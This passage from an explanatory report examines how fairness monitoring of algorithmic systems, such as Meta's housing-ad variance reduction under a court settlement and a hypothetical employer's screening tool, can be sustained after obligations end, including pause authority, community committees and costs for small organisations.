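The court's oversight, the regular reports and the targets were all due to end with the settlement's term on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running to the same standard since. The later part of the term is also poorly documented. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, which cover only the first 20 months of the arrangement, when it still had almost two years left.

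Meta's handling of job and credit ads gives some indication of what it does when nobody can enforce a target. The settlement covered only housing ads, but in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) Meta promised to extend the system to US ads for jobs and credit. It did so, and in January 2025 it replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, according to its *Ads and Commerce*.

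Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, with three audiences each time.

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| None | 60–65% |

When the researchers labelled the ad as a job or credit ad, the result was closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing one, and the variance stayed above 10%. They infer that Meta applies looser standards where the settlement does not bind it. They tested only one ad, on small audiences in one state, so the finding cannot establish how the system treats job ads in general. Still, the same company's system corrected much less where there was no agreed target. If the pattern holds more widely, a company may keep its monitoring software after an obligation ends but quietly let it do less.

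Three features of the settlement probably helped sustain the monitoring: reports were due on fixed dates, the parties had agreed on the measure and the acceptable gap before seeing the results, and Meta could not relax the targets alone. Because these features began and ended together, the case cannot show which mattered most. The settlement depended on a federal lawsuit, and such lawsuits are less likely now that federal policy gives disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

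### What an organisation can arrange for itself

Most organisations will never be under a court order, so they have to create their own obligations. CSIRO's guidelines on diversity and inclusion advise them to set up continuous monitoring and improvement from the outset, assess both the team and the system regularly, and make changes based on what they find. Starting early helps because money and staff for monitoring are easier to get before launch. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide who will do the monitoring, what results should worry them and what they are allowed to do in response.

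For the hypothetical employer with the screening tool, a written plan could settle these points before the tool goes live. It would name one manager responsible for monitoring as long as the tool is in use, name a successor in case that person leaves, and give the manager a yearly budget separate from the development project's. When the running total of excess gaps passes the alarm level of 0.10, the provider would have a week to run the old and new versions on the same applications. If the update caused the gap, the employer would go back to the old version. If nobody had found the cause after two more weeks, the manager could pause the tool without asking the recruiters who rely on it.

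Agreeing on the response beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Before launch, nobody knows whether recruiters will lose 10 candidates or 100 to a correction, so recruiters have less reason to argue for a lenient rule. The plan should also cover loosening a correction. British police leaders reversed a stricter facial recognition threshold after it produced fewer leads. A rule agreed in advance could have required them to publish their reasons and tell the data protection regulator first. People would still have disagreed about how many leads were worth giving up, but others could have joined that discussion.

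The power to pause a system also needs to belong to someone whose own success does not depend on keeping the system running. A city official stopped Amsterdam's welfare pilot, a decision that would have been much harder for a project manager.

A rigid plan that stopped the employer's tool at every alarm would stop it about once a year for no reason. The plan could instead require an immediate pause only when the gap is large, and an investigation first when it is smaller.

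### Giving affected people a role

In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose involving the public in all five phases of a system's life. Citizens, subject specialists and technologists jointly frame the problem, then design, build, deploy and maintain the system. At deployment, a charter assigns responsibility for harms that emerge later, and the partners decide how long the model will be considered valid and what would trigger a rollback. People affected by the system can contest its results.

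The last phase, which the paper calls co-maintenance, assumes that the system, the law and social norms will keep changing. Regular audits cover technical performance, ethics and the quality of participation. A citizens' assembly or standing committee can recommend that the operator update the system, suspend it or retire it. In the employer's case, a committee of former applicants might notice that the tool marks down people with career breaks, a pattern that a comparison by ethnicity would not reveal. The committee could also comment on the data before the provider retrains the model, for instance by questioning whether past hiring decisions are a good guide to who is suitable.

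A committee that can only recommend suspension depends on the operator's goodwill. Mushkani and colleagues say that communities should have veto rights, but they have not examined how a veto would fit with the operator's legal responsibilities. If a committee vetoed a correction and applicants then suffered discrimination, the employer would probably still be liable. Mushkani and colleagues also warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation formally consults people but ignores what they say.

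The proposal came from a literature review and four three-hour workshops held in Montréal in early 2024 with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. No lay citizens took part, so the plan for sharing power with affected people does not yet include their views on whether they want this role or have time for it. Mushkani and colleagues state that nobody has evaluated the lifecycle in practice and that the workshops do not establish that it reduces harm.

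The evidence for the other arrangements is uneven too.

| Arrangement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets and an outside reviewer | Meta met its housing targets, and outside tests confirmed that the system reduces variance |
| A permanent team after launch | In interviews, recommender teams described finding new biases in live systems |
| Alarm levels set in advance | Simulations have measured how fast they detect a change, but not whether staff respond |
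| Authority to pause | Amsterdam used it to end a pilot |
| Affected people on a standing committee | A proposal without a field trial |

Only the first of these arrangements has been measured repeatedly on a large live system, and the public evidence for it comes from a single company. The others are sensible inferences from failures elsewhere. A good test would compare similar organisations with and without a given arrangement over several years, recording how often each measured its fairness gaps and what it did when they widened.

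### The cost for small organisations

Meta could spread the cost of its system over an enormous number of ads. A small employer has many of the same fixed costs, such as collecting group data and setting up the calculations, but makes far fewer decisions. InfoJobs, for example, needed months of a data scientist's work to build its privacy-preserving system.

Results are also less useful when there are few applicants. A firm with 50 applicants a week, a tenth of the hypothetical employer's number, would need more than two years of data to measure a gap to within 3 percentage points. By then its provider might have updated the tool several times. If the firm were required to run its own statistical monitoring, it would have more paperwork but learn very little about the tool.

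The provider is better placed to measure the gap, because it can see results from many customers and has to build the software only once. It should still look for employers or types of job where the gap is much larger than average, as the Stanford researchers did with the pymetrics data. The small firm would keep the tasks that only it can do, such as logging recruiters' final decisions, passing on complaints and pausing the tool if the provider reports a problem.

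Involving community members costs money, even for a small organization. One workshop participant told Mushkani and colleagues that monthly meetings could last only if the budget covered childcare and travel for community members. A committee of ten that met monthly and paid each member $150 per meeting for time and expenses would cost $18,000 a year. A city that screens thousands of welfare applicants could justify that more easily than a shop that hires six people, so it makes more sense for the provider or an industry body to run one committee for all of a tool's customers.

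Whoever does the monitoring will try to pass on the cost. In the tests, Meta's advertisers paid about 12% more to reach each person, and neither the company nor the reviewer told them. The increase would affect a landlord with one flat to let more than a national developer, and the landlord might advertise less. Ebadolahi's standards would require platforms to tell advertisers about such increases and keep them as small as possible. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta bear part of the cost, for example by changing how it sets prices for ads that offer housing, jobs or credit.
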